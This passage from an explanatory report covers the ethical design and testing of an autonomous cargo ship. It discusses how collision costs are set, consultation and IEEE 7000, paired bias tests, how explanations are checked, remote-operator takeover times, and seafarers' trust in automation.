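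Whoever sets the rule for calling a tug has to decide whose losses to count. Suppose the example ship loses its link and holds position in a rising wind. A tug costs 8,000 euros, and waiting to see whether the wind drops raises the chance of running aground by 0.9 percentage points. If the company counts only 600,000 euros of damage to the hull, waiting costs an average of 5,400 euros, so it waits. If it also counts 2 million euros for cleaning the shore and compensating fishermen, waiting costs an average of 23,400 euros, so it calls the tug. In *Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships*, Tsimplis discusses an arguable legal obligation to call for salvage help when a ship is in distress, and thinks new designs should satisfy it.

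Commercial pressure can also reduce safety margins without anyone changing a safety setting. Suppose the planner's cost for a collision is set at 5 million euros. In the original example, slowing down then cuts the expected cost of a collision by 75 euros and adds 60 euros in delay, so the ship slows down. The company later signs a contract with penalties for late delivery, and an employee raises the cost of delay from 10 to 20 euros a minute. Slowing down now adds 120 euros in delay, so the ship keeps its speed.

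The company can prevent this by fixing the price of delay that the planner uses in safety decisions, or by treating any change to it as a safety change. IMO also wants companies to maintain the master's overriding authority, so a master can slow the ship down whatever the planner recommends. This authority helps only if the master notices what the planner is doing. A master who works ashore may also face more pressure from the sales department.

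### Work and authority taken from seafarers

Removing the crew protects seafarers from drowning, fire and long absences from home, but it also eliminates their jobs. Suppose a crewed version of the example ship would employ 14 seafarers, half of them on leave at any time, while the remote operations centre employs six people. That is a net loss of eight jobs, and the six at the centre may be in another country. Lera St.Clair lists job losses, new skill requirements and unequal effects across places among the wider consequences of autonomy.

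A company that automates a ship can still choose whether to consult the crew and whether to retrain them as remote operators. One can argue that shipping has always shed jobs as engines have improved, and that a company does not owe anyone a dangerous job. These arguments are a fair defence of automation, but not of every way of carrying it out. The crew's experience would be useful in remote operation, because under the MASS Code remote operators should meet at least the qualification standard in the international convention on seafarers' training.

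The division of authority between the master and the software is an ethical choice that is easy to overlook. Margareta Lützhöft and Thomas Porathe, in *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), describe a system of rules and design in which people are always the backup. If advanced equipment fails, the crew can use simpler controls, such as a handwheel on a valve. On the example ship nobody can reach the handwheel, yet the master is still responsible for the ship's safety. The designers have to decide which actions the master can order from shore and which the software can refuse. They could easily make someone answerable for decisions that he or she could not change.

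### Whether obeying the law is enough

A company might say that it will obey maritime law and leave ethics to others. Critics sometimes underrate this position. Governments negotiated the rules, other ships rely on them, and a shipping company has no mandate to impose its own moral views on others at sea. A good deal of research also aims at legal compliance. For example, the MAXCMAS project at Queen's University Belfast set out to make autonomous ships comply with the existing collision regulations.

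The main difficulty is that many designs comply with the law. A planner may price a collision at 3 million euros or at 5 million, and the law allows either as long as the ship keeps to a safe speed. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities* (2025) points out that COLREG has no explicit order of priority for complex encounters. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* explains that the law has relied on people to interpret it, through standards such as the "ordinary practice" of seamen. A company that promises only to comply has ruled out the worst designs, but it still has to choose among those the law allows.

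*Roboethics and the Collision Regulations*, an opinion article in The Maritime Executive, argues that COLREG should not be the starting point. Under the present rules, officers on a crewed ship sometimes have to give way to a machine-controlled ship, and they may be more likely to make mistakes because the situation is unfamiliar. The article proposes that machine-controlled ships should keep clear of crewed ships, and that COLREG should apply unchanged when two machine-controlled ships meet.

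The strongest objection to the proposed rule is that COLREG works because each ship's role is clear to both sides. Under the proposed rule, every yacht's crew would need to know whether software or a person is steering the ship ahead, and this can change during a voyage. The article suggests that autonomous ships identify themselves by lights, radio and AIS, but many kayakers have no receiver. It also accepts that governments would need to amend COLREG. Until they do, an autonomous ship that gives way when it should hold its course could turn into the path of a ship that is correctly avoiding it.

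The company can still act on part of the argument by having the ship change course before there is a risk of collision, when COLREG's duties to give way or hold course do not yet apply. This adds little time in open water, and the other crew does not have to work out what the ship will do.

*The Moral Machine at Sea* argues that maritime law has gaps because it was written for human seafarers. The problems it identifies are applying rule 2 of COLREG to machines, the moral limits of machines in rescues under article 98, algorithmic bias, and job losses. It therefore recommends that ships meet ethical as well as technical standards.

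Ethics may not fill these gaps reliably, since the mariners in L. He's survey disagreed about what to do. Regulators can also fill them. IMO debated limited rescue duties in 2024 and adopted a chapter on rescue in 2026, which gives companies a clearer answer than philosophy did. But the planner needs a value for C before the ship sails, and IMO has not proposed one, so the ship will use the supplier's value unless the company chooses its own.

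## Checking that the ethical choices are justified and carried out

Suppose the company has listened to local kayakers, weighed the cost of delays, and decided that the example ship's route planner should count a collision as a loss of 5 million euros. A technician then installs an old settings file that sets the figure at 3 million. The company can justify the 5 million figure, but the route planner doesn't use it. The ship that steered closer to the anglers than to the tanker had the opposite problem, because its software carried out the supplier's priorities exactly but nobody could have justified those priorities to the anglers.

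To check whether a choice is justified, the company examines the reasons for it and listens to the people affected. Simulated voyages cannot show that 3 million euros was a defensible figure, however many the company runs. To check whether the ship acts on the choice, the company tests the ship, because problems such as the old settings file will not come to light in a meeting with kayakers.

### Reasons, consultation and review

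The simplest way to check a choice is to ask for its record. For each item on its list of ethical choices, the company can write down the setting, alternatives, reasons, date and name of the person who decided. Anyone who objects to the figure of 5 million euros then knows whom to ask and what to argue against.

A record of the reasons for each setting is worthless if somebody makes up the reasons afterwards. An auditor can check for this by comparing the dates of the entries with the software's change history. If the supplier chose 40 settings over two years and an employee entered all 40 reasons on one afternoon, the employee probably made them up. Another bad sign is a record that lists no advantages for any rejected alternative.

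Consultation produces objections and local knowledge. Kayakers might explain that they cross the route in groups at dusk, when the cameras work badly. Under the MASS Code's approval process, the company identifies the "relevant stakeholders" and discussions start as early as possible, but IMO does not specify whether the stakeholders include people in other boats. Consultation is usually pointless if the company has already signed the contract for the ship. To show that it listened, the company can publish each objection with the change it led to, or the reason for changing nothing.

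An independent reviewer can find mistakes that everyone involved has an interest in overlooking. The reviewer should choose which settings to examine, inspect them directly and be free to publish a disagreement. A review provides little assurance if the reviewer hopes for more work from the supplier and reads only what the supplier sends.

### Turning values into requirements with IEEE 7000

Unlike these procedures, IEEE 7000 sets out a process for turning a value into something engineers can build. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published the standard in 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the same text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

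The team first describes the system and the place where people will use it. It then puts three questions to a wide group of affected people, each based on a moral theory. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give them roughly as follows:

- What good and harm would the system do if people used it on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
- How would it affect people's characters in the long run? (virtue ethics)
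- Which principles does it affect that the team members would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

For the example ship, the question about character might bring up an issue that a safety analysis would miss, such as whether remote operators gradually stop caring about the people on the water, whom they never meet.

Managers and representatives of the affected groups rank the resulting values and compare the ranking with the law and existing ethical guidelines. The team turns the values into "ethical value requirements", preferably with testable limits. Engineers then identify what could stop the ship from meeting each requirement and add a control against each obstacle. A numbered "Value Register" links every control to its value, so an auditor can find out why a line is in the ship's specification.

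The process seems to bring up concerns that a team might otherwise miss. Spiekermann and Winkler cite three case studies in which each participant named 16 to 19 values on average. They also describe students who studied a shop's system for tracking customers. Students who had first read a list of standard values picked privacy as the main ethical issue, while those who visited the shop found that elderly customers cared most about getting help. A company that starts from a published list of values may likewise miss what kayakers worry about.

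This evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the method. Spiekermann and Winkler belonged to the group that drafted the standard, and according to *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), its developers ran four case studies themselves, including one with a telemedicine start-up. The start-up's managers had already fixed its business purpose, so they were less willing to change it. A company buying a nearly finished ship is in a similar position.

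A more basic difficulty is that the process ranks core values and does not trade them off against each other. If safety ranks above punctuality and the company takes this literally, the ship can never leave port, because every voyage carries some risk. The planner needs to know how much delay to accept for a given reduction in collision risk, and a ranking does not specify this.

ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that following the process cannot guarantee an ethical system. They do not prescribe what is ethical or give specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness. A company could follow every step, file a complete register and still put a low value on kayakers' lives, although the register should at least show this.

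### Could the people at risk reasonably object?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that these cases tend to have a particular focus, such as safety or security, and proposes a form of the method for ethical claims. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for arguing that using a system is ethically acceptable overall. The template's main claim is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. Somebody will object to almost any ship, so the company has to ask whether the objection would persuade people seeking terms that everyone could accept.

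To support this claim, the company fills in three tables, which show who benefits from the ship, who bears its risks, and whose freedom to run their own lives it restricts. It then looks for unacceptable combinations. No group should only bear risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit should get compensation. A first attempt for the example ship, with the tables combined, might look like this:

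| Group | Benefit | Risk | Control over the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company and its customers | Cheaper transport | Financial loss | The company can stop the ship |
| Seafarers it replaces | Retraining for some | Loss of work | None |
| Ferry passengers | Slightly cheaper goods | A small risk of injury | The ferry's captain can call the remote operations centre |
| Kayakers | None | The highest risk of death | None |

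The kayakers bear risk but get no benefit. Under Porter and colleagues' working assumption, the company should not put the ship into service until it has changed this, for example by paying for a safety boat on summer weekends.

An employee could easily cheat by writing "cleaner air" in the kayakers' row, on the grounds that the ship replaces lorries, and the problem would disappear from the table. To prevent this, Porter and colleagues want evidence of how likely each benefit is, and monitoring to check whether people receive it.

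The company then checks that the ship does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a mixed team, including people at risk or their representatives, compares its judgements about particular cases with ethical principles and practical facts. The team suggests changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should take part; otherwise the most powerful participants might get their way.

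An outsider can challenge the resulting argument point by point. So far it is only a template, which Porter and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary robo-taxi service. They do not settle how to measure many of the benefits and harms, and they warn against using the template as a tick-box exercise.

### From a value to a test

Suppose these procedures lead the company to adopt the principle that people in small craft should be at least as well protected as people in large ships. The company must first decide what "protected" means. Assume a collision kills a person in an open boat half the time, and a member of a large ship's crew once in 200 times. If both vessels face the same chance of a collision, the person in the boat is 100 times as likely to die. Equal protection from death would require the autonomous ship to make collisions with open boats 100 times rarer than collisions with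 large ships.

The company may doubt that it could achieve this, let alone demonstrate it. It might settle for giving small boats at least as much room and passing dangerously close to them no more often. It should then record that this falls short of the principle, and explain the reason to the people in the boats. The full chain might look like this:

| Step | Entry for the example ship |
|---|---|
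| Principle | People in small craft are no less protected than people in large ships |
| Requirement | In otherwise identical encounters, the ship gives a small boat at least as much room, and comes within 300 metres of it no more often |
| Threat | The ship detects small boats later, so it turns later |
| Control | The ship slows down when it can detect small boats only at short range |
| Test | Paired encounters with a small boat and a large ship |
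| Evidence | Recorded tracks, the software version, the settings file and the name of the person who checked them |

An auditor should be able to follow the table in both directions. The settings file matters because test results apply only to the settings that were tested. If the ship compared its file with the approved one before each departure, it would detect the technician's mistake.

### A paired test

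The test repeats an encounter, changing only the other vessel. In the simulator, a six-metre open motorboat approaches from starboard at 8 knots, and engineers record how close the example ship comes to it. They then rerun the encounter with a 120-metre cargo ship on the same course and at the same speed, in the same weather and light.

A kayak would not work in this pair because it cannot reach 8 knots, and neither would a fishing boat with its nets out, because a different collision rule would apply. Kayaks need their own pairs, each with a large ship moving just as slowly. The engineers should also measure distance from hull to hull. If they measured between the vessels' centres, the cargo ship's bow could be up to 60 metres closer than the measured distance, and large ships would seem to get more room than they do.

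Suppose the engineers run 200 different encounters in this way, and the ship passes the motorboat an average of 80 metres closer than it passes the cargo ship. The differences have a standard deviation of 300 metres, so the standard error is 300/√200, or about 21 metres. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38 to 122 metres closer, so the difference is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Without pairing, the difference would be harder to detect. If passing distances have a standard deviation of 600 metres, two unrelated sets of 200 encounters would give an interval from 198 metres closer to 38 metres farther away.

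A small test can make an unfair ship look fair. With 20 pairs, the interval would extend about 130 metres either way, and the company might conclude that there was no difference. The test should therefore have to rule out a disadvantage of more than, say, 50 metres.

Averages can also hide the most dangerous encounters. If the ship gives the motorboat 40 metres more room than the cargo ship in 190 pairs, but detects it late in the other 10 and passes 760 metres closer, the average difference is zero. The company should also count close passes. Suppose that in 12 pairs the ship comes within 300 metres of the motorboat but not the cargo ship, and in 2 pairs the reverse. If the type of vessel made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

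The engineers then repeat the test, but give the navigation software the exact position, course and speed of each vessel. If the average difference shrinks from 80 metres to 10, most of it came from the sensors, and better cameras or a lower speed should help. If it stays at 80 metres, the software itself treats the two vessels differently.

### When manoeuvrability is a good reason

The supplier may reply that large ships need more room because they turn slowly. This is sometimes a good reason, but other reasons can hide behind it:

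| Reason for giving a large ship more room than a small boat | Does it justify the difference? |
|---|---|
| The large ship turns or stops slowly | Yes, if the software treats small boats that cannot manoeuvre in the same way |
| The large ship can leave only a narrow deep channel by running aground | Yes |
| The small boat can get out of the way | Only if its crew have seen the ship and the boat is fast enough |
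| The small boat returns a weak radar echo | No. The ship should allow for this by slowing down |
| Damage to the large ship would cost more to repair | No |

Small boats sometimes have the better claim to extra room, because they are less predictable and easier to swamp.

The supplier's explanation, that the ship gives less manoeuvrable vessels more room, is easy to test. The engineers rerun the encounters with a motorboat whose engine has failed, and tell the software about the failure. Suppose the ship passes a tanker at 900 metres, and the motorboat at 600 metres whether or not its engine works. Manoeuvrability then cannot explain the 300-metre difference. If the ship gives the disabled boat 900 metres, the result supports the explanation, but at sea the ship would still have to detect the failure itself.

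### The Code's principles for software

Chapter 10 of the MASS Code contains eight principles for software, which IMO wants companies and Administrations to consider during approval. Each allows for some useful evidence, but none includes a number:

| Principle | What could count as evidence | What has no measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 Proportionality | Logs showing that the company used the software only as the concept of operations allows | How much automation is proportionate |
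| 10.2 Reliability | Test results for every version of the software | How reliable it has to be |
| 10.3 Safety and security | A risk assessment that includes people on other vessels | How much remaining harm is acceptable |
| 10.4 Transparency and explainability | Records of data sources and design decisions; tests of what staff understand | What an "appropriate understanding" is |
| 10.5 Accountability | A named organisation for each program; audit reports | How thorough an audit has to be |
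| 10.6 Robustness | Tests in varied conditions | How varied the conditions have to be |
| 10.7 Controllability | Trials in which remote operators check and override the software | How quickly they have to succeed |
| 10.8 Unintended bias | Paired tests | What bias is, and how much is too much |

Under the transparency principle, all of the software's decisions should be explainable, so that "relevant personnel" understand it. A company can therefore test people's understanding as well as the software itself. For example, it could pause a recorded encounter, ask a remote operator what the ship will do next and why, and compare the answer with what happened. The relevant personnel probably do not include the crews of other vessels, who also need to predict what the ship will do.

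The accountability principle calls for oversight, impact assessment and audits to ensure accountability for the software's "performance and reliability", but it does not mention the software's priorities. So a supplier could produce a complete audit trail without revealing who decided how much weight the software gives to avoiding a collision. The company's contract should require the supplier to name whoever made that decision.

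Logs are an important part of the evidence. In another chapter, IMO recommends that they contain enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and that companies keep them for at least 30 days. The example ship makes about 51 passages in that time. If it passes too close to a small boat on average once in 100 passages, a 30-day log has a 60% chance of containing no example. A company that wants to detect unfair treatment therefore has to keep its logs for years. It should also secure its own access, because the Code provides for access only by the Administration and marine investigators.

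Robust software should perform "consistently with intended objectives". The software that protected the tanker instead of the anglers met that standard, so robustness is not evidence that the objectives are good.

Controllability includes the means to verify the software's behaviour at any time. A remote operator can easily see that the ship has turned, but to judge whether it turned for a good reason, the operator would need to see the manoeuvres that the planner rejected and the cost it assigned to each.

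The principle on bias does not define bias or specify who should be protected from it. Because the principle covers only "unintended" bias, it would not apply to a supplier who deliberately gave kayaks a lower weight. IMO suggests using software quality standards to apply the eight principles and lists several references, but not IEEE 7000.

### What an explanation can show

Learned systems make the transparency principle harder to meet. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. It explains that a neural network's decisions are hard for remote operators and nearby crews to understand because the network has many interconnected parameters and may be biased by incomplete or skewed training data. The review favours systems that present each decision with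 its reasons and the alternatives, and displays that trace the decision to a COLREG rule.

The explanation displayed for a ship's manoeuvre may come from a separate program that examines the inputs and outputs of the one that chose the manoeuvre, so it can be plausible and still wrong. Suppose the explanation is that the ship is turning to avoid a ferry on its starboard side. Engineers can rerun the encounter without the ferry. If the ship makes the same turn, the ferry was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. If 30 out of 200 explanations fail this kind of check, remote operators should not rely on the display.

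An accurate explanation identifies only what influenced the ship's choice, and people still have to judge whether it was a good reason. For example, a ship might accurately report that it steered closer to anglers because a tanker would cost more to repair. Porter and colleagues distinguish the transparency of the machine from the transparency of the human decisions behind it. Questions about priorities often depend on the human decisions. Software might highlight the part of a camera picture that led it to recognise a boat, but this would not reveal that the supplier had collected 40,000 training pictures of cargo ships and only 300 of kayaks.

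It is also not enough for engineers to disclose the goals and rewards they used to train a system, because the system may not have learned what they intended. Krasowski and Althoff's controllers, for example, kept breaking COLREG despite added rewards for following it.

### What remains unverified

Reasonable people will disagree about the figures even after careful consultation, but the company can find out where the disagreement matters. In the earlier delay calculation, the ship slows down if the planner values a collision at more than 4 million euros. If the people consulted suggest anything from 5 to 50 million, the ship will slow down whichever figure the company picks. If they suggest 2 to 10 million, the company's choice determines whether the ship slows down, and the company should record the losing arguments so that someone can reopen the question later. It can verify that it considered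 the objections fairly, but not that its figure is correct.

Good seamanship is partly tacit, so nobody can write all of it into requirements, but mariners can often recognise it. The company can show a panel of mariners two tracks through the same encounter, one by the ship and one by an experienced captain, and ask which they prefer without revealing which is which. If they choose the captain's track in 140 of 200 encounters, the ship lacks some part of good seamanship, even if nobody can specify it. The panel should include people who sail small boats, since merchant officers may be too used to small craft keeping clear of them. Its verdicts provide little evidence about situations that none of its members has faced.

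Suppliers may treat the objective function, the formula that the software uses to compare manoeuvres, as a trade secret. IEEE 7000 requires partners to be willing to give access to their systems, and Spiekermann and Winkler accept that a company may have to give up some preferred suppliers. To avoid this, an independent reviewer could read the formula under a confidentiality agreement and answer agreed questions, such as whether any part of it depends on what a vessel is worth. If the supplier refuses, the company must rely on weights that testers estimate in a simulator, and these estimates may be wrong for other encounters or after the next update.

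True dilemmas are too rare to sample from real passages. At the rate assumed earlier, one in a million passages, the example ship would meet one about every 1,600 years. Testers can create dilemmas in a simulator and check that the ship follows the company's written rule. However, they choose how many people are in each simulated boat, and the real ship will often be unable to determine that number. Testers also cannot show that the ship would recognise a dilemma nobody had imagined.

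A ship can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Suppose it gives small boats plenty of room in every test. The engineers may have designed it to protect people who capsize easily, or the software may avoid anything with an unsteady track, as small boats have when they bob in the waves. If the software is only avoiding unsteady tracks, the ship might pass small boats much more closely on a calm day. Testers can tell these explanations apart by simulating a small boat in flat water and a large ship with an unsteady track. Each test can rule out a bad explanation, but others may still fit all the results.

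Another approach is to build the reasons into the design. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that ethical behaviour takes more than meeting safety constraints, and proposes agents that learn an explicit ranking of reasons, in which a strong moral reason can override some of those constraints. A ship built this way might exceed its usual wave limit to reach a life raft, and could log the reason. This would make the ship's priorities much easier to inspect, but only for decisions the ranking controls. For example, the ship cannot apply a reason to protect a boat if its detection software has already misclassified the boat as a wave.

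## Testing human takeover and matching trust to performance

When the ship's software makes a bad decision, the remote operator may be the only person who can correct it in time. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should be able to understand, supervise and override the software, but IMO gives no figure for how quickly they should take over. The company therefore has to test how quickly and how well its operators take over, and whether they step in at the right moments, which depends partly on how much they trust the ship.

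### Understanding, supervising and overriding

An operator can be good at some parts of taking over and poor at others. To test whether an operator understands the situation, engineers can stop a simulated passage without warning, blank the screens, and ask where the nearest vessels are, what the ship is about to do and what would change its plan. An operator who can answer only with the screens on may have been reading the display without following the traffic.

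Engineers test supervision by adding problems to the simulation. In some runs, the software should detect the problem and call the operator. In others, it should carry on as normal, so that the operator has to notice the problem without help. Without the second kind of run, the test leaves out every mistake that the software does not recognise.

To test overriding, engineers time how long the rudder takes to move after the operator's command, then watch what the software does. If the operator only reduces the speed, the software may keep steering a course it calculated for 12 knots. If the operator cancels a turn to starboard halfway through, the officer on another ship may already have reacted to it. Engineers also need to test handing control back, since the software may resume a plan that is three minutes old. On the example ship, the master works from the same centre as the remote operator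 and can also intervene, so in one test the two should give conflicting orders.

Operators who know a test is coming will probably be more alert than usual, so some tests should be unannounced and take place towards the end of a night passage.

### The operator's two minutes

The eight-minute warning assumed for the example ship leaves the remote operator two minutes to check the software's manoeuvre and step in.

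There are few measurements to compare this with. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues suggesting that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels can last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations. Car drivers are usually faster. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. But a driver is already at the wheel with the road in view, while a remote operator may first have to work out which of four vessels has the problem.

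*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the company's problem. The 32 participants, navigators or video gamers, watched simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. They supervised one vessel or three, with or without a decision support system. Each participant handled one event that the automation detected and one that they had to detect themselves.

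Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. The length of the monitoring period affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. That may not hold for the example ship, whose five-hour passages are ten times as long as the longest monitoring period. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall, but with about 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

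*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer and perhaps more realistic time. The study asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. The masters said they needed 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency to get there and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do. Some gave times of up to 10 minutes, and more experienced masters did not report shorter times. These times are recollections, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator does not have to make. However, an operator who has been dealing with another ship initially knows as little about the situation as a master who has been asleep.

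The time budget below combines these figures with assumptions. The first column allows 20 seconds to take control and 45 to understand the traffic, and the second uses the masters' 2.9 minutes for both.

| Step | Operator watching this ship | Operator called from other work |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the desk | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| The operator takes control and understands the traffic | 65 seconds | 174 seconds |
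| The operator chooses a manoeuvre | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The operator enters the command and the ship receives it | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Total | 105 seconds | 214 seconds |

An attentive operator finishes with 15 seconds to spare. An operator called away from other work is 94 seconds late, which leaves the ship less than two and a half minutes for a manoeuvre that needs four. To make up this time in a head-on meeting with a 20-knot ship, the sensors would have to detect the other ship at 5.1 nautical miles instead of 4.3. Alternatively, the software could call the operator as soon as it detects something. This would give the operator the two minutes that the software takes to confirm the vessel and choose a manoeuvre, but the operator would also have to check every false echo.

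The quality of the alert matters too. In the most stressful calls the masters remembered, 27 out of 37 found the junior officer's explanation effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. The example ship has nobody on board to explain an alert, so its operator has to rely on the alarms.

The company should judge the results by the slowest responses, because operators who take 90 seconds on average may take 150 in a real encounter. It should also look at each operator separately. Suppose each of the centre's six operators does 10 tests, and together they succeed in 55 of the 60, or 92%. If one operator accounts for all five failures, the ship has only an even chance of a successful intervention during that person's watch.

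### How many ships one person can supervise

The example ship has its own operator, which is expensive, and the company will eventually want that person to supervise more ships. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a remote operations centre in Norway has supervised three vessels at once for the first time, including the Yara Birkeland. According to Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), an earlier research project, MUNIN, planned for up to six ships per operator in relaxed conditions.

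Suppose each ship needs the operator's attention 10% of the time, and the ships' needs are independent. With n ships, the share of time in which two or more need attention is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

| Ships per operator | Time when two or more need attention | Minutes in five hours | Calls that come while the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 3 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8 | 19% |
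| 5 | 8.1% | 24 | 34% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 34 | 41% |

The last column is less reassuring than the 2.8%, which on its own may lead a manager to conclude that one operator can easily look after three ships. If a call takes six minutes to deal with, each ship makes about one an hour, so three ships make 15 calls in five hours, and about three of these come while the operator is busy with another ship. The second ship then waits three minutes on average, but even an attentive operator had only 15 seconds to spare. Many calls will not be urgent, so the company should record how long each could have waited.

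The calculation also assumes that each ship needs attention independently of the others. But a storm raises the waves under every ship on the same coast, and a fault in a mobile network can cut off the whole fleet within a second. Suppose each ship still needs attention 10% of the time, but such shared events account for half of it. With three ships, two or more then need attention at once 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. With five ships, the chance that two or more need attention at once falls slightly, from 8.1% to 7.4%, but the chance that all five do rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20.

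Sharing ships between operators helps with ordinary overlaps between calls. If two operators look after three ships each, at least one of them faces two calls at once 5.5% of the time. If they share all six ships, there are more calls than operators only 1.6% of the time. IMO supports this arrangement by recommending that a desk showing alerts for several ships be able to pass some of the ships to another desk. However, an operator who takes over a ship may know little about it and take longer to understand its situation.

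Sharing helps much less in a storm, when all six ships may need help at once. The company could assign fewer ships to each operator whenever the forecast is bad, and should ensure every ship can reach a fallback state without help. It should then test the centre by having every ship request help at once. Veitch and colleagues' result for three vessels is a reason to run these tests before adding even a second ship.

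### What seafarers trust

Operators' trust affects how soon they step in, and many future remote operators will be former seafarers. A 2023 survey on Norwegian ships, with nearly 7,000 responses, shows that seafarers' trust depends heavily on the technology in question. Aalberg reports in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* that 2,016 bridge officers rated their trust in the automation already on their ships at an average of 4.08 out of 5. All the seafarers surveyed rated their trust in increased autonomy at an average of 2.19.

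These figures come from different groups answering different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how much less the same person trusts an autonomous ship. Officers rated statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems", while the questions on autonomy asked whether it would make seafaring safer. Someone who expects autonomous ships to be as safe as crewed ones would have to disagree that autonomy makes seafaring safer.

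In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), Aalberg found that officers who were more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less. Each extra point on a five-point scale of professional commitment was associated with a 21% lower trust score, after he allowed for age, experience, type of ship and other factors. He suggests that these officers may fear that autonomous ships will leave less room for seamanship and professional judgement.

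Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik also analysed written answers from 1,009 of the captains and mates. They identified 12 topics using a statistical model that groups answers by shared words. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the topics with examples. Respondents wanted people to be able to override the automation, and asked who would maintain the equipment and evacuate passengers. Many worried about their own skills, which surprised Aalberg. One complained that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm for everything.

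This analysis covers about half of the surveyed officers, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to write an answer. The answers therefore show what officers worry about but not how common each worry is. The company can still use them as a source of tests. One respondent asked how a ship would handle a total power failure, and another did not want to meet an autonomous ship that ignored the bad-weather route in four-metre waves. A supplier should be able to address both concerns.

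*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust changes during an encounter. At Delft University of Technology, 26 seafarers watched a simulated bulk carrier avoid a container ship crossing from starboard. In some runs the carrier turned to starboard, as COLREG requires, and in others it turned to port. There were also runs in which it turned to starboard unusually early or at the last feasible moment. Participants believed that software was in control, but an experienced operator was secretly steering.

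Trust held steady in routine navigation, fell when the ship chose its manoeuvre, stayed low while it turned, and partly recovered afterwards. The changes were small, with average ratings at the five stages ranging from 3.62 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard at the normal time than when it turned to port, so its behaviour did affect their trust. But the study found no significant evidence that the pattern across the five stages depended on the direction or timing of the turn. Participants may have become less confident simply because the situation had become more dangerous.

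Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network that estimates the probability of low, medium or high trust at each stage from trust at the previous stage and the ship's choice of manoeuvre. For the turn to port, it gives a 33% chance of low trust during the manoeuvre. Such a model might help a company predict when operators will be tempted to step in, but it cannot show whether they should. Its data also came from people who watched each run and rated the ship afterwards, but could not intervene.

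### Measuring trust by what operators do

The usual way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. Körber's covers people's opinions of the system, their familiarity with similar systems and their general readiness to trust. It is cheap, and a company can use it before and after training. But a trust score of 4 out of 5 cannot be compared with a success rate of 91%, so the questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is too high or too low.

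Stated trust may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Conceição and colleagues combined questionnaire answers into an index of confidence in autonomous ships and used it to split participants into a more confident and a less confident half. They found no statistical evidence that the two halves manoeuvred differently when they met other vessels. The questionnaire may be part of the reason, because answers meant to measure the same thing agreed only moderately. Their consistency scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

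The company can ask operators how many out of 100 crossing encounters they expect the ship to handle correctly in fog, and how many in clear weather. It can then compare these estimates with test results for the same conditions.

Interventions provide the strongest evidence. Suppose two operators each supervise 200 simulated encounters, of which the software mishandles 20:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
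|---|---|---|
| Interventions in the 20 encounters that the software mishandled | 6 | 19 |
| Interventions in the 180 encounters that it handled correctly | 2 | 70 |

Supervisor A trusts the software too much, and supervisor B trusts it too little. B seems much safer than A in the simulator, where software mistakes are far more common than at sea. Suppose that at sea the software mishandles one encounter in 1,000, that every necessary intervention succeeds, and that 5% of unnecessary interventions turn a good manoeuvre into a bad one. In 10,000 encounters, the software alone would produce 10 bad outcomes, compared with about 13 under A's supervision and about 195 under B's.

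On these assumptions, the ship would do better without supervision. If only 1% of unnecessary interventions go wrong, A reduces the bad outcomes to 8, while B still raises them to 39. The company therefore has to measure how often its operators spoil a good manoeuvre and how often they correct a bad one.

### Too much trust and too little

The standard example of too much trust in automation at sea is the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship that ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995. Soon after it left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose, and the receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot followed these estimates for about 34 hours, taking the ship some 17 miles off course. The officers had a second, independent positioning system but did not compare the two. Aalberg quotes the NTSB's finding of "overreliance on the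 automated features" of the bridge system.

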